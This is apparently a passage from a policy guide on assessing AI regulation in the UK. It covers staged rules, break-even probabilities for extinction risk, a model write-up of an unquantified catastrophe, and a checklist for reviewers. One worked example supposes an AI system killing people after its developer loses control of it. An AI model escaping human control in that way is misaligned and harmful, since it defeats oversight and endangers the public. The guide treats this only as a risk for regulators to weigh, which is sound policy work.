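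### Acting in stages

Officials can also start with a modest rule and decide later whether to tighten it. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because the harm could be near-existential, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution but stay willing to reopen their decisions.

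The same theory can support doing less. *The Value of Waiting*, from the US think tank AEI, uses it to argue against passing AI bills, on the grounds that regulators can hold their authority in reserve until they know more. *Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course, in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term but build the information, legal powers and expertise to regulate well if they need to.

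Waiting avoids costs that people can't recover, but option 3 has relatively few of them. DSIT put the option's transitional costs, such as setting up the regulator, at £51.2 million. Most of the remaining £7.5 billion consists of annual costs that would stop if Parliament repealed the rule, although companies that had closed would probably not reopen.

DSIT planned to review its policy within three years. At its average yearly costs, choosing option 2 and postponing option 3 by three years would save about £2.5 billion. If extinction is the only harm at stake, the delay is worthwhile unless option 3 would have cut the chance of extinction during those years by more than about 1 in 53,000. Officials could use what they learn by year three under either course, so the comparison only has to weigh the money saved over those years against the protection lost.

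Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that regulators' ability to learn from AI's use in the real world generally favours faster adoption. Officials can't learn about extinction that way, so a staged plan for catastrophic risks has to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and other evidence available before a disaster.

A staged rule also needs a review date and a list of findings that would bring the review forward. For example, officials might promise a review in two years, or within three months if tests show that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. They should say in advance which results would lead them to tighten or relax the rule. They should also decide what happens if they miss the review date, as UK departments often do. If the rule lapses, the public loses protection through an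 oversight, and if it continues, businesses may go on paying for precautions that no longer work.

### How to write up the tail

Whichever rule ministers use, they need an honest account of the risk. Farber suggests borrowing a format from US environmental impact statements, which agencies write to assess how a project would affect the environment. The White House's environmental council, the CEQ (1986), dropped an earlier requirement for worst-case analysis and told agencies that lacked important information to state what was missing, explain its relevance, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the impacts by generally accepted methods. This applied even to low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The format suits AI because it requires officials to set out the evidence behind a fear, so that readers can judge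 how speculative it is.

An impact assessment also has to help ministers compare options, so it needs a little more:

1. Name the event, with its death toll and the period covered.
2. Explain why it has no probability. Disagreement among experts is a reason, but the word "unquantifiable" alone is not.
3. Give the break-even figure for each option.
4. State which option the risk favours, and why. In 2023 OMB asked agencies to assess how unquantified effects might change the ranking of options.
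5. List the evidence that would allow a number, and who will collect it.

For the UK's 2023 assessment, the passage might have read:

An AI system could kill everyone in the UK within the next ten years if someone used it as a weapon or its developer lost control of it. Officials give no probability, since no such event has happened and experts disagree widely about the danger. On this risk alone, option 2 would justify its cost if it lowered the ten-year probability by 1 in 380,000. Option 3 would be better only if it lowered the probability by a further 1 in 19,000. Officials doubt that option 3 would do so, because most of its cost falls on businesses that merely use AI. The central team in option 2 could give early warning, which favours option 2 over no new rules. Before the first review, the team will survey experts and test how often developers' safety checks miss dangerous abilities.

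A reader may disagree with this judgement about option 3, but can see what to dispute.

### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers can raise most of these points without new guidance. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for US agencies, already has separate steps for evaluating unquantified effects and for describing uncertainty. Reviewers can start by listing every harm in the problem section and looking for each one in the tables that compare the options.

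| Question | Likely fault if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does every harm in the problem section reappear in the comparison of options? | Officials used a harm to justify acting, then ignored it when choosing how to act. |
| Does catastrophe have a separate row or rating? | A single rating treats extinction and minor harms alike. |
| If the assessment omits catastrophe, can officials explain why? | They may never have considered it, which differs from judging it negligible. |
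| Did officials consider a rule for the few developers who could cause the catastrophe? | Every option may be badly targeted, or needlessly expensive. |
| Do the cost and the probability cover the same number of years? | Pairing ten years of costs with a yearly probability makes the break-even figure about ten times too high. |
| Did officials compare each option with the next cheapest, as well as with doing nothing? | A strict option may pass because of benefits that a cheaper one would also bring. |
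| Can officials describe, step by step, how the rule would prevent the event? | The rule may pass only because the assumed loss is enormous. |
| Did officials accept equally weak evidence for costs and for benefits? | Guesses about costs enter the total, while guesses about safety remain in words. |
| If officials relied on a worst case, did they look for one under every option? | They may have overlooked a disaster that the rule itself could cause. |
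| If officials recommend waiting, did they estimate how much warning they would get? | The review may come after the catastrophe. |
| Did officials name someone to collect the missing evidence, with a deadline? | The next assessment will probably have the same gap. |
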